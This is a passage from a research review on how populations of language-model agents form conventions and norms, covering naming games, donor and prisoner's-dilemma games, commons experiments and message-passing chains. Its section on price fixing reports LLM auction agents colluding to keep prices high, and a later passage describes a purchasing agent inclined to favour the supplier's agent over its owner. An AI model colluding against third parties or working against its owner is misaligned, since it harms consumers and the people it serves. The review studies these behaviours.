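Committed agents could overturn a convention in every case, but the share of them needed varied. Only three of the eight thresholds fall within the 10% to 40% range predicted in theory. Claude's threshold of 21% is close to the 25% or so that Centola and colleagues found in people, and Claude's groups also showed the weakest preference between the letters. That makes sense if the human figure applies to names that are about equally attractive. When a model favours one name, a single committed agent may be enough to establish it, while replacing it may take two-thirds of the group. In Centola and colleagues' simulations of people, by contrast, a bias toward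 the old name raised the threshold only slightly.

The exact percentages are uncertain. The team ran each experiment ten times, or three times for Llama 3, whose agents also remembered three rounds instead of five. For the other models, the minority had to win within 30 population rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time.

### Did the models already know the answer?

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, social scientists Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raise two objections to the claim that the agents developed conventions spontaneously.

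One of their objections is to a line in the program's code that, after a match, cuts an agent's list of names down to the one that matched, as in step 4 of the original game. This guarantees that an agent is more likely to reuse a name it has just succeeded with, so they call that reuse trivial.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answer that the rule is a standard part of the naming game. They say the puzzle is how pairs that have agreed on different names come to share one, and the rule doesn't explain this because it acts on each pair separately. This is fair, but experiments by other teams give a better answer by showing that conventions can form without the rule. In 2026 two teams ran naming games in which the program only kept a list of recent rounds, and many of their groups still reached agreement.

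The more serious objection is data leakage, meaning that a model reproduces a known research result from its training data. That data probably includes the scientific literature on coordination games. An agent would make the same moves whether it worked out a convention with its partners or recalled how such games usually go, so researchers can't tell from the moves which it did.

Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled any theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most models recognized a coordination game and said that a player should repeat whatever had just worked. Fewer, though still many, predicted the outcome correctly. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the letters would help, since a model can still recognize the game's structure. They suggest inventing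 a game that no model could have read about, but admit that this would be hard.

Ashery and colleagues make three main arguments in reply.

The team asked eight models, five times each, whether they were facing a single player or a population. Every answer was a single player, which is unsurprising because the prompt tells them there are two players. So the models can't have been acting out what they had read about populations, but they could still have been recalling how to play with one partner.

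**Sticking with the first success would block agreement.** Suppose one pair matches on Q and another on M, and all four agents then follow the advice to repeat what worked. The group stays split permanently. To reach agreement, some agents have to give up a name that has worked for them, so the models were not simply carrying out the strategy they described when asked.

**Minorities of committed agents can reverse a group's convention.** This rules out a script that leads to a fixed result, because a model following one would ignore the committed agents. The agents could still be following a remembered rule of thumb, such as "repeat what worked, and otherwise copy your partner", because that rule would also lead them to switch once they had met enough committed agents.

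The strongest evidence in the reply is the zero in the table above. Llama 3.1 groups that started in full agreement on Q drifted to M without any committed agents, although every round they remembered had been a success. Following textbook advice would have kept them on Q. The response probabilities suggest how the drift happens. An agent with two successes on Q still tries M about 1% of the time, and a partner that has one success on Q and then meets M switches to M 94% of the time. The corresponding moves from M to Q are rarer at both steps.

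Both sides are partly right. Barrie and Törnberg show that an agent's way of responding to a partner could come from its training, and the original experiment does not rule this out. Ashery and colleagues show that the group's choice depends on how the agents interact, and the models could not have learned from a textbook whether the group would settle on M or Q.

The leakage is a serious problem for researchers who use agents as stand-ins for people. It matters less for predicting what agents will do, since deployed agents were trained on the same texts. Barrie and Törnberg mention a similar finding about people, that economics students reach the textbook outcome in coordination games more often than others do.

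### Following a majority without memory or reward

Another experiment gave agents no points for agreeing, so the prompt no longer looked like a textbook game. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; final version in *Science Advances*, 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia gave each agent in a group one of two meaningless opinions, such as "k" or "z", with half the group holding each. Their program then picked one agent at a time and showed it a list of all the other agents, described as its friends, with the opinion each one supported. The agent answered with the opinion it wanted to support, and the program updated the list. Agents had no memory and couldn't see their own current opinion. The program also swapped the two labels at random between turns to cancel out any preference for one of them. This didn't work with labels such as "yes" and "no", because the models preferred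 "yes" too strongly.

Nine of the ten models followed the same formula closely. If *m* is the share of agents supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second, the chance that an agent picks the first opinion is

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here tanh is a standard S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. At β = 0, the agent picks either opinion with equal probability. When opinion is split 60 to 40, *m* is 0.2. An agent with β = 1 then joins the majority 60% of the time, which reproduces the existing split. With β = 3 it does so 77% of the time, so the majority grows. No lasting majority forms when β is below the critical value of 1. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others.

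Complete agreement needs a stronger force, and the required force rises with the size of the group. An agent facing a unanimous group still dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has an expected N × e^(−2β) dissenters, approximately, at any moment. That number falls below one when β exceeds ½ ln N, which is about 2 for 50 agents and about 3.5 for 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold more carefully. A group agrees quickly when β is above the threshold, but the expected time grows exponentially with group size when β is below it, so in practice the group never fully agrees.

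For most models, β also falls as the group grows, so each has a largest group that can reach full agreement. The estimates are:

- Llama 3 70B: about 30 agents
- GPT-4o: about 80
- GPT-4 Turbo: about 1,000
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet: more than 1,000, the largest size tested

In groups of 50, the weaker models, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo, never reached full agreement in 20 attempts, while GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus always did. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also the only model that didn't fit the formula, since it tended slightly to go against small majorities. The researchers then let groups split whenever they failed to agree. A group of 150 Llama 3 agents split repeatedly until the subgroups were small enough to agree.

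De Marzo and colleagues compare these limits with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 150 to 300 stable relationships, and conclude that the best models coordinate beyond human scale. The comparison is strained because Dunbar's number is about keeping up relationships, while the agents read a list and named one of two letters. The results for the largest groups also rest on very few runs, with only one for GPT-4 Turbo at 1,000 agents. In *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the results show a basic ingredient of cooperation, not an ability to work together on complex tasks.

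The experiment shows that agents will follow a majority even when nobody tells them to and nothing is at stake. ScienceAlert warns that agents writing software together might, for example, keep choosing an inefficient function just because it is already common in the code.

These results seem to contradict those of Flint and colleagues, since larger groups find it harder to agree in De Marzo's experiment but become more predictable in Flint's. Flint and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the agents know. Their agents know only their own recent rounds, while De Marzo's see the whole group. The experiments also define agreement differently. De Marzo and colleagues require every agent to hold the same opinion at once, so a single dissenter in 1,000 counts as failure, while Flint and colleagues count a group as settled when 98% of recent pairings match.

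### Longer memory and different networks

In the experiments so far, any agent could meet any other, or could see them all. On a real network, an agent deals with some agents often and with most never. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) had agents play the naming game on eight fixed networks of 16 agents, with each agent connected to three others. In four of the networks, which they call decentralized, short chains of contacts linked any two agents. The four centralized networks had tighter clusters or longer chains between distant agents. The agents ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose among ten letters and remembered their last two, five or ten rounds. The researchers ran each combination of network and memory length 18 times, for a total of 432 runs of 1,600 pairings each.

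A run counted as settled once the number of letters in use fell to about its final level and stayed there. That level could be more than one letter, so agents in a settled group might still use different letters.

| Network | Rounds remembered | Pairings until settled | Final rate of matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralized | 2 | 419 | 99.6% |
| Decentralized | 10 | 615 | 85.2% |
| Centralized | 2 | 926 | 94.2% |
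| Centralized | 10 | 190 | 89.1% |

With longer memory, agents settled on letters more slowly in decentralized networks and almost five times faster in centralized ones. But in the centralized networks, each cluster settled on its own letter and kept it, so agents matched well with their neighbours while the network as a whole stayed divided. In both kinds of network, longer memory left more letters in use at the end.

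The agents' decision rule helps explain this. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared the agents' choices with two standard rules from game theory. A player using reinforcement learning repeats whatever has earned it the most. A player using fictitious play expects partners to do what recent partners did most often, and responds to that. If an agent has played C three times and met F each time, it learns only that C is bad under reinforcement learning, but it chooses F under fictitious play. Fictitious play matched the agents' choices better at every memory length. It is also essentially the rule in Centola and colleagues' model of human players.

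Under this rule, an agent that remembers ten rounds of C needs six rounds of F before F is the more common letter in its record, while an agent that remembers two rounds needs only two. Long memory therefore makes agents slow to give up a local habit, as the theory of critical mass also implies. Agents that linked one cluster to another heard different letters from different clusters and matched less often than other agents in the same network. This gap was larger with longer memory.

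The experiment used one model, Gemini, and small groups. To check whether other models would choose the same way, the researchers showed two of them 240 situations from the runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter as Gemini in 95.4% of cases, and GPT-4o mini did so in 94.2%. The rule therefore isn't specific to Gemini, although nobody reran the full game with the other models.

### Choosing partners and mixing models

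Mehdizadeh and Hilbert kept the connections in their networks fixed, but on many platforms connections change because software decides who sees whom. Saab and Abdallah (2026), in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, had ten agents play 200 rounds with ten nonsense words and varied how the program chose partners. They used small models whose internal scores can be inspected, so they could measure how strongly an agent favoured each word as well as which one it picked.

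Their runs with random partners and copies of a single model show most clearly what memory contributes. Without any record of earlier rounds, none of 45 groups ended in agreement. Still, 21% to 26% of pairs in these groups picked the same word at the end, depending on the model, compared with 10% expected from random choice. That excess is convergence, since copies of a model tend to like the same words. With a record of three or ten rounds, every group agreed at least briefly, and most stayed in agreement to the end. This further rise depends on transmission, because agreement disappeared completely when the researchers left the partners' words out of the record in some of their other groups, so a longer prompt alone was not enough.

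Together with De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, this supports one of the predictions about complex contagion. Agents without memory can follow a group when they see all its members' choices at once, but not when they meet the members one at a time.

Choosing partners by similarity kept groups divided. When the program paired only agents with similar preferences, mixed groups of four models ended in agreement in 17% of runs with memory, and never held it through the last 20 rounds. One reason was that agents with unusual preferences often had no partner. Saab and Abdallah tested this by keeping the number of conversations the same but choosing the participants at random, which raised the rate of agreement to 62%. But when the program gave every agent a partner in every round and still matched them by similarity, none of 27 groups ever agreed. A platform that mostly shows agents posts from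 like-minded agents could plausibly have a similar effect.

Contact between agents didn't always lead to influence either. One mixed group repeatedly split eight to two by model family, with the majority saying "sol" and the rest "vel". Agents running on the model Yi had about a thousand encounters with agents using a different word, and adopted that word in only 1.5% to 3.0% of them. Yet groups of only Yi agents agreed easily. Gemini, Claude and GPT made nearly identical choices in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's check, which suggests that larger commercial models might agree more easily in mixed groups, but the check didn't put them in a group together.

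Some groups also reached agreement and then lost it. In the comparable runs, this happened every time with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, but in only 3 of 72 runs with the 32-billion version. The smaller model gave too much weight to recent information. When two remembered partners had used one word and the most recent had used another, it favoured the most recent word 92% of the time, compared with 25% for the larger model. This may partly explain why agreement was lost, though in a direct test, groups disturbed by one conflicting record always recovered.

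Saab and Abdallah then replaced the nonsense words with answers to exam questions and found that agreement did not indicate that an answer was right. On 100 difficult questions, groups of six agents with random partners all settled on the right answer in 14% of runs and all on the same wrong answer in 28%. When the program paired similar agents, these figures fell to 8% and 18%, but average accuracy hardly changed.

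### Keeping notes

In all these games, a program supplied any record an agent had, but agents doing real work often have to decide for themselves what to write down. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) tested what difference this makes when two agents have to invent a code.

One agent, the sender, sees four objects, such as a small red circle and a large blue square, and learns which of them is the target. It sends a short string of letters with no agreed meaning. The receiver sees the same four objects and the string, and guesses the target. Both then learn the right answer. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The pair plays 200 rounds, and both agents run on GPT-5.4 mini. Every agent can see the last 20 rounds. Some also keep a private notebook of up to 150 words, which they rewrite after each round.

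With 25 possible strings for the eight objects, pairs with notebooks were right 87% of the time in the last 50 rounds, compared with 75% for pairs without. With 64 strings, pairs with notebooks were right 76% of the time and pairs without 58%. In a single series of runs with 64 strings, agents without notebooks scored 52% whether they could see 20 past rounds or 40. Agents with notebooks reached 94% with ten. The likely reason is that when there are many strings, a recent history contains too few examples of each, while a notebook can keep a meaning long after the round that established it.

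Notebooks didn't always help. With 27 strings, pairs with and without notebooks both finished at about 65%, and with eight strings both averaged 54%. Most settings had only one to three runs, and Talebirad and colleagues describe their results as indicative.

The notes also caused problems. Some senders kept reassigning strings to different objects in their notebooks, so what the receiver had learned was no longer true. Another kind of memory, a list of ten entries that agents edited one at a time, helped them organize a code early on. But old and contradictory entries piled up, and accuracy was only 53% at the end of the 27-string game. Talebirad and colleagues suggest telling senders to treat an established meaning as fixed, but they haven't tried it.

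## Experiments on cooperation and punishment

In the naming game, an agent scores more points by adopting its group's letter. Many human norms are harder to keep because they require members to give something up, such as part of their income or part of a day's catch. Each member does best by breaking the rule while everyone else follows it. To test whether agents can sustain such rules, researchers have mostly used games that economists and political scientists devised for studying people.

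### The donor game

In each round of the donor game, players meet in random pairs of one donor and one recipient. The donor can give up an amount c to provide the recipient with a larger benefit, b. If everyone gives, everyone ends up richer, but any single donor keeps more by refusing. In the standard experiment, the same two players never meet again, so a recipient can't return a favour. A donor therefore gains from giving only through indirect reciprocity, in which other players learn of the gift and treat the donor better as a result.

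The simplest rule is to give only to players who have given. A player that refuses to give saves c now, but a later donor that knows about the refusal will withhold b. Refusing therefore doesn't pay if

qb > c

where q is the chance that a donor knows the recipient's record. If a gift is worth twice what it costs, donors need to know the record more than half the time.

This rule has a weakness because, while everyone is giving, players who give to anybody do just as well as those who check records, and the indiscriminate givers can become common by chance. Stingy players then have the advantage again, because few donors still refuse them. Theorists have identified eight rules that avoid the problem when records are simply good or bad. Under all of them, a donor that refuses someone with a bad record keeps its own good record. To apply such a rule, donors need to know whether a player refused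 and whom it refused.

### Ten generations of agents

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), groups of 12 agents, all running on the same model, played the game for 12 rounds. Each agent started with 10 units, and recipients received double what donors gave up. Before playing, each agent wrote a one-sentence strategy, which it was shown again whenever it had to donate. The donor also saw what share of the recipient's resources the recipient had given in its last donation, and to whom. It saw the same information about that earlier partner's previous donation, and so on for up to three steps.

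After the game, the richer half of the agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, wrote their own strategies and joined the survivors for the next game. This continued for ten generations. A norm could outlast the agents that started it only through the written strategies.

Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each of three models. They then repeated it with a punishment option, which let a donor give up some units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's.

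| Model | Cooperation over ten generations | Encounters with punishment | Effect of the option to punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Grew in three of five runs | 0.06% | Average wealth rose |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Grew in several runs, then crashed | 14.29% | Average wealth fell sharply |
| GPT-4o | Declined slightly in all five runs | 1.65% | Little change |

Claude agents formed cooperative communities in three of five runs, so Vallinder and Hughes go too far when they write that Claude "reliably generates cooperative communities". In those three runs, first-generation agents gave away 50%, 53% and 54% of their resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group has to start above some threshold of generosity to become cooperative, although five runs are too few to establish one. Copies of one model under the same rules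 could therefore end up generous or stingy depending on a few early strategies.

The strategies also changed. One first-generation Claude agent opened with a 40% donation and then gave the average of the last three donations it could see. A tenth-generation agent opened with 62%, gave most weight to the recipient's own last donation, and used a separate formula for recipients who had given less than 24%. It also had a rule for raising donations near the end of the game, which was useless because agents never knew how many rounds remained. GPT-4o's opening donation fell from 20% to 6% between the two strategies that Vallinder and Hughes compare.

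Information about third parties seems to have helped agents cooperate. When donors could see only the recipient's last donation, cooperation grew less among Claude agents and not at all among Gemini agents. This fits the theory that a norm lasts only if it distinguishes justified refusals from selfish ones.

The punishment result is harder to interpret. Claude's agents punished only a handful of times across all five runs, so the punishments themselves can hardly explain why those groups grew richer. The prompt warned agents that others might punish them, and that threat may have been enough. The result could also be due to chance, since the outcomes varied so much between runs.

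It is also unclear how much of Claude's improvement came from selection. New agents rewrote the survivors' advice, and new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from. If Claude tends to make any strategy a little more generous when rewriting it, donations would rise even if the survivors were chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge this possibility. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) includes a comparison without selection, but in a different game, so the question remains open for the donor game.

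### What newer models do

The three models date from 2024. Nobody appears to have rerun the ten-generation donor game on models from 2025 or 2026, but several teams have run related experiments.

Many experiments on cooperation use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People who play the game once cooperate about 37% of the time. Rates also changed between model generations, falling from 50.3% to 1.5% between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano and rising from 8.3% to 56.8% between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash. Owners who upgrade their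 agents could therefore change how a group behaves even if its rules stay the same.

In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) added selection by simulating populations of 12 in which successful types of strategy could replace others. Four newer models wrote the aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. When the three types started out equally common, the cooperative type took over most often for ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative model, whereas GPT-4o had come last in the donor game. But when eight of the twelve members started out aggressive and the program reversed a tenth of all moves at random, the aggressive type took over in 52% to 77% of runs, compared with the 67% expected if success made no difference. Cooperation had therefore lost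 most of its advantage.

Cooperation depends on the game as well as the model. GPT-4o's donations declined in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, but in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, populations of 50 GPT-4o agents kept cooperating through 100 generations of a prisoner's dilemma played on networks.

The experiment most similar to the donor game is in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* by Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026). The recipient posts a public comment on the donor in one of five tones, from approving to harshly critical, and agents can't look up one another's records. Without this gossip, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick agents never gave, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agents gave 8% of the time. Gossip consistently raised cooperation across the eight models tested, and agents gradually stopped giving to persistent defectors. Reasoning models gave only when a good reputation would benefit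 them, while chat models often gave even when giving didn't benefit them.

A habit of giving regardless of the consequences can look like a norm. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) shows how to tell the two apart. Six players hold 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds they can pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool ends up below 120 units, everyone loses their remaining savings with a stated probability. An equal share of the target is 20 units each. If that probability is below 50%, the group does better on average when nobody pays.

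Four of the five models paid about an equal share at every level of risk above zero, and the fifth, Grok 4.20, paid far more. Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero and paying had no benefit. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, for instance, paid 20.9 units each, but 0.3 when the prompt added that only the agent's own final payoff mattered. The same addition reduced Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's payments from 20.0 to 1.4 but hardly changed Grok's. Human groups playing by the same rules reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

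Such a habit can keep a group cooperating until a member with a different habit joins. Groups of six Gemini agents always met the target. When one of the six was a Qwen3-235B agent, which usually contributed nothing in the last round, the group met the target in only 11 of 30 games. The other players could not punish it.

Copying successful players can make this worse, because an agent that contributes less than the rest of its group earns more. When Huynh and colleagues simulated imitation within a single group of six at 90% risk, it favoured Qwen, and groups reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% when models were picked at random. In larger, mixed populations, imitation favoured Gemini instead. Huynh and colleagues also cite a 2026 follow-up, with Vallinder and Hughes among its authors, in which agents' prompts became selfish when individuals competed but stayed cooperative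 when whole groups competed. Size alone does not protect a group from selfish agents. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that welfare collapsed for all three models it tested as the selfish share of a group grew.

### Punishing those who don't punish

Agents usually lose something by punishing cheats, so those that leave it to others do better. The political scientist Robert Axelrod modelled this problem in the 1980s. In his model, each agent has a level of boldness, which makes it more likely to cheat, and a level of vengefulness, which makes it more likely to punish cheats it sees. Because punishing puts an agent at a disadvantage, vengefulness tends to decline, and cheating then spreads. Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a rule that members should also punish anyone who sees cheating and does nothing. Agents that ignore cheating then risk punishment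 themselves, so enforcement can last.

In a 2024 experiment with language-model agents, Horiguchi and colleagues found that the agents could arrive at metanorms by talking to one another. Anagnou and Salge point out in *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) that when the prompt made agents both very bold and very vengeful, almost all of them cheated in two of ten runs, and they punished those who punished cheating. Horiguchi and colleagues explain that the other agents saw punishing cheaters as "behavior that disrupted order".

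Those two unsuccessful runs fit a theoretical result, cited by Anagnou and Salge, that punishment can stabilize almost any behaviour, whether or not it benefits the group. So seeing agents rebuke one another doesn't show that they are enforcing a useful rule.

Much of the result was also built into the experiment's design. The researchers set the agents' boldness and vengefulness in the prompt, and the more successful strategies gained a larger share of the next generation. The agents themselves contributed the reasoning about whom to punish and why.

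### Norms for a shared lake

Other experiments give agents more freedom to state their own rules, but differ in how much the researchers supply. Ren and colleagues supplied a lot in the system they built in 2024. Its four modules create and represent norms, spread them, evaluate them and make sure that agents comply. The agents can word a rule themselves, but the researchers wrote the code that turns it into a norm. The system shows that engineers can build agents that handle norms, but it can't show that agents without those modules would develop norms.

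In 2024 experiments by Piatti and colleagues, agents shared a renewable resource, such as the fish in a lake. They decided how much to take, talked about it and reflected on the results. The groups tended to overuse the resource, but cooperation improved when the prompt stated that the lake would be empty if everyone fished more than a certain amount. The researchers set the payoffs and, with this prompt, also supplied most of the argument for restraint. The agents still had to agree on limits and keep to them.

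Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, removed the explanation of payoffs, so agents had to learn from experience what fishing and punishing led to. In each round, agents chose how hard to fish, could give up some of their own payoff to punish someone, saw how others were doing, and proposed and voted on a rule for the group. The program then showed everyone the winning rule. A run ended when the fish ran out, when an agent starved or after 50 rounds.

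Gupta and colleagues then removed parts of this design for three of the models. Groups lasted 16 rounds on average when agents could neither vote nor learn from others, 18 when they could only learn from others, and 27 when they could only vote. Voting alone sometimes worked better than voting and learning together, especially among agents that started out selfish. This is probably because the best-off agent in a round has often just overfished, so copying it spreads the overfishing. Imitation benefits a group only when strategies that succeed now also tend to succeed later.

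The researchers partly shaped the rule here too, by designing the vote and giving each agent an initial belief, such as preserving the lake for future generations or catching as much as possible while fish were abundant. But the choice of model affected the final norms more than the initial beliefs did. With plentiful fish, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o groups usually lasted about 30 rounds whichever belief they started with, while DeepSeek-R1 groups often reached the 50-round limit.

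### Groups that resemble people only on average

If a group of agents behaves like a group of humans, that is also weak evidence that both follow the same norm. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used LLM agents to repeat an experiment in which hundreds of people played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a network. They called the choices green and brown so that models would be less likely to recognize the game. Of nine models, they studied in detail the version of Llama 4 that came closest to the human cooperation rate.

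Cooperation among the agents fell early and then levelled off, as it did in the human experiment. In both experiments, cooperation was similar on a regular grid and on a network where some members had many more neighbours than others. Even the averages matched only roughly, though, with people cooperating 37% of the time on the grid and agents 29%.

Some people cooperated often and others seldom, but most agents on the grid stayed close to the average, and their cooperation rates varied less than half as much. People become steadily more likely to cooperate as more of their neighbours do so. Agents often responded more sharply, and after an agent on the grid had defected, the relationship was the reverse of the human one. On the uneven network, players who cooperated at random at the average human rate would have matched the variation among people better than the agents did.

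Since the researchers chose the model because it fit the human average, that fit is weak evidence about agents in general. The mismatch in how agents and people respond to others matters more for norms, because a norm consists of how members respond to one another. A measure that would help a human group, such as showing people that their neighbours cooperate, might affect agents differently even if both groups started at the same level of cooperation.

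### Price fixing

Cooperation within a group can harm people outside it. In July 2025 Lech Mazur published *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*. Liberman's Language Log post cites the report as an example of the practices Liberman expected agents to develop without anyone designing them.

Price fixing resembles the donor game in that each seller gives up a sale it could win by undercutting the others, and all of them profit if everyone holds back. Whether it amounts to a norm depends on what happens to a seller that cuts its price. The evidence on this comes from simpler programs. Anagnou and Salge describe a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing algorithms learned by trial and error in a simulated market. The algorithms kept prices above the competitive level and punished price cuts with temporary price wars. The prices they settled on varied across 1,000 runs with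 identical settings.

Those algorithms had no language and were not trained on text about cartels, so sellers can learn to collude, and to punish defectors, from profits alone. Language-model agents can also negotiate in words, and their training data probably includes a great deal about price fixing, so they may start colluding sooner. Vallinder and Hughes leave open how to build agents that cooperate when it benefits society but refuse to collude against it.

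### Which norms agents bring with them

Anagnou and Salge argue that almost all these experiments leave out the most important question, which is what norms agents would form from the things they already care about, or act as if they care about. A norm needs a stake, something that members act as if they care about and that others can threaten or reward. In the games, the researchers supply the stake. Vallinder and Hughes, for instance, told agents to finish with as many units as possible. Once agents pursue a payoff competently, the payoff structure largely determines which norms appear. The experiments therefore show that agents can sustain norms, but not which ones they would form without a stake supplied by researchers.

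Experiments on people usually specify payoffs too, but Anagnou and Salge reply that we know a lot about what people value outside the laboratory and very little about what agents value. They give the example of a purchasing agent whose owner tells it to get a good deal, while its training inclines it to help the supplier's agent. Nobody has assigned a numerical value to either aim, so we can't use a table of payoffs to predict what many such agents would come to expect of one another.

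They propose three tests for a norm, none of which requires agents to think as people do:

1. Behaviour in the group becomes more alike.
2. The pattern disappears when members can no longer reward or punish one another, unless the same group enforced it earlier.
3. Other groups in similar conditions settle on different patterns.

By this standard, the shared letters in Ashery and colleagues' naming game count as a norm, but only a weak one because groups favoured some letters. This standard is broader than one that requires a sense of what members ought to do. The large groups in Flint and colleagues' simulations fail the third test because they always ended with the same word.

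The equal payments in Huynh and colleagues' experiment seem to be a regularity that fails the second test. The game had no punishment, and agents paid even when there was no risk to avert. They also paid when their partners were scripts that always gave nothing, although the agents didn't know this. The payments are better described as a habit the models brought to the experiment, probably from training. Vallinder and Hughes's Claude groups come closer to passing, because their cooperation weakened when donors knew less about past behaviour, and similar groups ended up with different levels of cooperation.

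Habits from training could still become norms once other agents can reward or punish them. Anagnou and Salge cite an experiment by Bito and colleagues in which models voted on questions with no right answer after hearing others argue for one side. Five of six models conformed more when others could hold their vote against them, such as in a named ballot or a vote that would count in a performance review. The models apparently act as if approval matters to them, and other agents can give or withhold it.

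To find out which norms result, Anagnou and Salge suggest comparing prompts that state a payoff with prompts that let the agent decide what matters. They also suggest testing models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, and replaying records from working systems with some of the channels between agents cut. Live platforms, where agents sometimes object to rule-breaking without any stated payoff, could provide such records.

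They add that researchers should measure what agents do after a rebuke, because an agent may apologize and carry on as before. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) found a similar gap between words and actions among eight agents that divided points between two arbitrary groups. When one member succeeded or was disgraced, the others changed what they said, even when they had to pay to say it, but treated the rest of the group the same as before.

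## Experiments on passing messages and traits from model to model

In most of these games, agents passed one another something small, such as a letter or a donation. A tip or an idea takes more words and can change each time an agent retells it. Researchers study those changes with a transmission chain, which works like the game of telephone. One model reads a text and writes its own version, a second model reads only that version and writes another, and so on. Psychologists have run such chains with people since the 1930s.

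### Handing on what an agent has learned

Of the chain experiments, the newest is the most like agents swapping tips, because each agent has to use the text it receives. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. One shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and the agent has to work out that two of the lamps display the settings the dials need. An agent's "life" in a world ends when it reaches the goal, runs out of moves or breaks a rule that ends the game, and the agent scores from 0 to 5. Each life starts from a different layout, so agents need to know the rules and can't rely on a memorized route. Each world's rules fit into 300 characters, and agents given this short version almost always succeed.

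Liu compared one agent that played eight lives and remembered them all with a chain of eight agents that played one life each. Agents in the chain received only a 300-character note from the agent before. They learned from these notes. With GPT-6 Astra, the last four agents in the chain averaged 4.12, compared with 2.21 for agents that started with nothing. But the single agent averaged 4.57 over its last four lives, and the chain did worse than the single agent with all six models. The eighth agent in a chain did about as well as the single agent did in its fourth life, or in its third with two of the weaker models.

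To find the cause, Liu changed the chain one step at a time. These are GPT-6.1 Sol's average scores over lives five to eight, in the ten worlds where its chains lagged most:

| What the player starts with | What the writer of the note has read | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A 300-character note | The previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note | The full record of every life so far | 3.47 |
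| The full record of every earlier life | (no note) | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of every earlier life | (no note) | 4.24 |

A new agent with the full record did as well as one that had experienced the events itself, so changing agents did not hurt performance. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. Liu picked these ten worlds for their large gaps, so they exaggerate the effect. Across all 56 worlds, the single agent led Sol's chains by 0.64, and letting the writers read the full record recovered 0.39 of that.

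The likely reason is that some rules take several lives to work out. An agent writes down its conclusions and leaves out observations it couldn't explain, so the next agent can't combine those observations with its own. When one of Sol's notes had a fact right, the next note did too 89% of the time, but a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. In worlds that Sol could solve alone within two lives, the chain lost almost nothing. Asking agents to record their evidence or keep a list of open questions made little difference, but a longer note helped a lot.

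This partly supports the prediction that groups retelling procedures in prose lose the difficult ones first, although these chains mostly failed to work out the difficult rules in the first place. The result also matters for a single agent that keeps condensing its own memory file, as those in AI Village do, because it is writing summaries of summaries, which was the worst arrangement in the table. Liu recommends keeping the raw record and rereading it for each new summary.

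The worlds are artificial, and Liu doesn't claim that the loss would be as large in real work. In an earlier experiment by Tessler and colleagues, chains of people did better. They learned unfamiliar video games about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives, but they could pass on both the rules and a route.

### What survives a hundred retellings

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, used much longer chains, in which no agent had to act on the text. They wrote a 195-word news story about a city renovating its libraries and passed it through 100 copies of Gemini 3.0 Flash, telling each copy to share the important parts with the next AI agent. On average, 8.8 of the 26 facts they tracked survived, in a text of about 50 words. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, and the number of facts hardly changed after that.

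The city's name survived in every chain, while quotations, percentages and expressions of doubt had a half-life of three steps or less. The models were asked for the important parts, which explains some of the difference.

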